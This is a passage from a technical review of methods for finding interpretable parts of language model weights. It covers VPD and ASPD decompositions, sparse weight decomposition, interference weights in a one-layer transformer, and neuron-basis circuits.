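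Many subcomponents in its attention layers have a recognisable role but span several attention heads. For example, one subcomponent of a query matrix is active on some forms of verbs such as "is". Together with a subcomponent of the key matrix, it detects such a verb used with "it". Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits for possessive pronouns and closing brackets. In what they call a proof of concept, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

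VPD's subcomponents were about as interpretable as the units of transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate an MLP using many units, only a few of them active at a time. The subcomponents also offered a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts. Explanations based on them are easier to turn into edits because they are parts of the MLP's real weights, whereas a transcoder computes a different function.

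VPD has not yet been shown to work on much larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four examples of text on which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, the language model succeeded 20% of the time with VPD's components, no better than guessing, and 62% with those from their own method, ASPD. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method and covers single matrices, while VPD was mainly demonstrated on a whole network. Still, it is evidence that VPD does not scale up without changes.

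ASPD also works on a matrix from Qwen-3-8B. It pairs each component with one feature of the network's activations, so the component is on exactly when the feature is. It learns from the output of the matrix itself, which gives a more direct signal in a deep network than the model's final output. Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's requirements that the components add up to the weights and survive ablation in any combination, after finding these had mixed or negative effects. Their method is based on the assumption that activation features are the right guide to the parts of the weights. Braun and colleagues had turned to weights partly because they doubted this.

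### Two sparse factors

Another approach needs much less training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use a technique from model compression to approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that contain many zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit. It takes the inputs where its column is nonzero, combines them into a single number, and passes this to the outputs where its row is nonzero. If 40 inputs affect 60 outputs through one shared pattern, the original matrix needs 2,400 connections, but a single unit needs 100. Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) thus assumes that a good unit has few connections. Unlike parameter decomposition, it does not require few units to be active on each input example.

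The program fixes the number of nonzero entries and adjusts A and B in turn to keep the matrix's outputs close to the original on a sample of real activations. A variant that uses no data fits A and B to the original weights instead. In a test on GPT-2 Small that removed 75% of the entries, the version fitted to activations predicted text better, even though its error in the weights was larger (0.415 of the matrix's overall size, against 0.366 for the variant without data).

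Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small, in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and in Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-2, SWD needed a few thousand tokens to reach a low error, while the methods that train a replacement needed about a million. The original version of VPD never became accurate enough for its circuits to be compared, which supports Cao and colleagues' finding. At equal accuracy, SWD's circuits had fewer connections than those of a transcoder or a modified VPD.

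The sparsity of the factors, and not just the extra layer of units, seems to account for this. Yan and colleagues also split the GPT-2 matrix exactly into dense factors, once by singular value decomposition and once with a random matrix, and both versions needed more connections per circuit. The sparse factors still have many connections, though. The GPT-2 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, and A and B together have half that many nonzero entries. Yan and colleagues count 9,208 units across twelve such matrices, or about 770 in each. If the tested matrix has about 770 units, each has some 1,500 connections on average. A circuit of even a few such units is far harder to trace by hand than Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing quotations, which has nine edges.

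They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a model trained from scratch with sparse weights:

| Model | Tokens used | Nonzero weights in the replaced matrices | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWD | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| SWD after fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2,884 million | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

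SWD used less than 1% as many tokens, not counting the text used to train GPT-2. The errors of the 48 approximations add up, so fine-tuning was needed to reduce the loss. This fine-tuning trained the nonzero entries to predict text, not to imitate GPT-2. The result is therefore a new sparse model derived from GPT-2, and it may compute its answers differently even though its loss is similar.

On two of four tasks, the fine-tuned model and the sparse-trained one had circuits of similar quality. The other two tasks involved Python documentation and choosing between names. On these, switching off the sparse-trained model's circuits barely reduced its performance or improved it, while SWD's circuits remained necessary. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their units are not unique and can change with the sample of activations, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries. They describe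 the circuits as explanations specific to one task and one procedure.

### Interference weights

All these methods try to divide the weights into better parts. It might be enough to start instead with parts people already understand and delete the connections that don't matter. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters.

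They describe the model in terms of tokens, positions in the text, transcoder features that stand in for its MLP, and the scores of possible next tokens. The direct effect of one of these items on another is a virtual weight, which they calculate by multiplying the matrices on the path between the two. The model's 2.9 million parameters produce about 331 million virtual weights. These weights cannot all vary independently because everything passes through only 256 residual channels.

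For example, the three concepts stored in two units earlier have directions 120 degrees apart, so if each concept is meant to raise only its own output by 1, it also changes the other two by −0.5. Nothing in the data justifies these extra effects. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" is an interference weight because it favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

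They measured each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions change without it:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance uses the model's probabilities p for those tokens. A large weight can have little effect if it favours a token that the model already considers very unlikely:

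| Added to the token's score | Probability of the token | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.026 |

The second weight is a quarter of the size of the first but about 13 times as effective. Helpfulness is the average rise in prediction loss when a weight is switched off, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Measuring helpfulness takes so much computation that Turner and colleagues used random samples of weights for the model as a whole.

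The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective weights did little damage at first. Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.00015, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing 85% still left about 50 million weights, 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1%, which is close to that count, made predictions much worse.

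A better measure of importance would probably not help much. In a sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. About 2.4% of all virtual weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but this is still around 8 million weights, and the estimate ignores how removed weights interact. Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is "still dense in this basis" and that the next step is to find better units. They assume that tokens and transcoder features are suitable units, but note that some of their features have several meanings.

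The pruned description is not fully faithful either. A virtual weight is a product of shared matrices, so deleting one does not correspond to any edit of the original weights. The average loss also barely reflects errors on rare inputs. And the network applies its interference weights even though they may be useless, so a description that omits the harmful ones describes a slightly better model than the real one. Towell and Shavlik's rules had the same problem when they corrected the network's mistakes instead of explaining them.

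### Ordinary neurons as units

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues report that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, the usual remedy for neurons with mixed meanings. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. These results challenge the belief that new units are needed because ordinary neurons are poor ones.

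They also studied questions that require the model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Small groups of neurons encoded single steps, such as finding the state, and changing their activity changed the answer. The method finds these neurons using gradients, without additional training, so it avoids both the computation needed for sparse training and the doubt about whether a replacement model works like the original.

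This is a serious objection to changing the weights, or even decomposing them, just to find a small set of units for a task. It does not show that each neuron has a single meaning, since a neuron can matter for verb agreement and do something unrelated in other texts. The SPD paper would also object to relying on gradients, though Arora and colleagues checked some of their neurons by changing them.

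A few neurons can also have many connections. In a dense model with 1,000 residual channels, 100 neurons have 200,000 weights into and out of those channels. An inspector can use Arora and colleagues' circuits to decide which neurons to look at, but still has to deal with dense weights to find out how those neurons compute their values. Sparse training and weight decomposition could still help with that.
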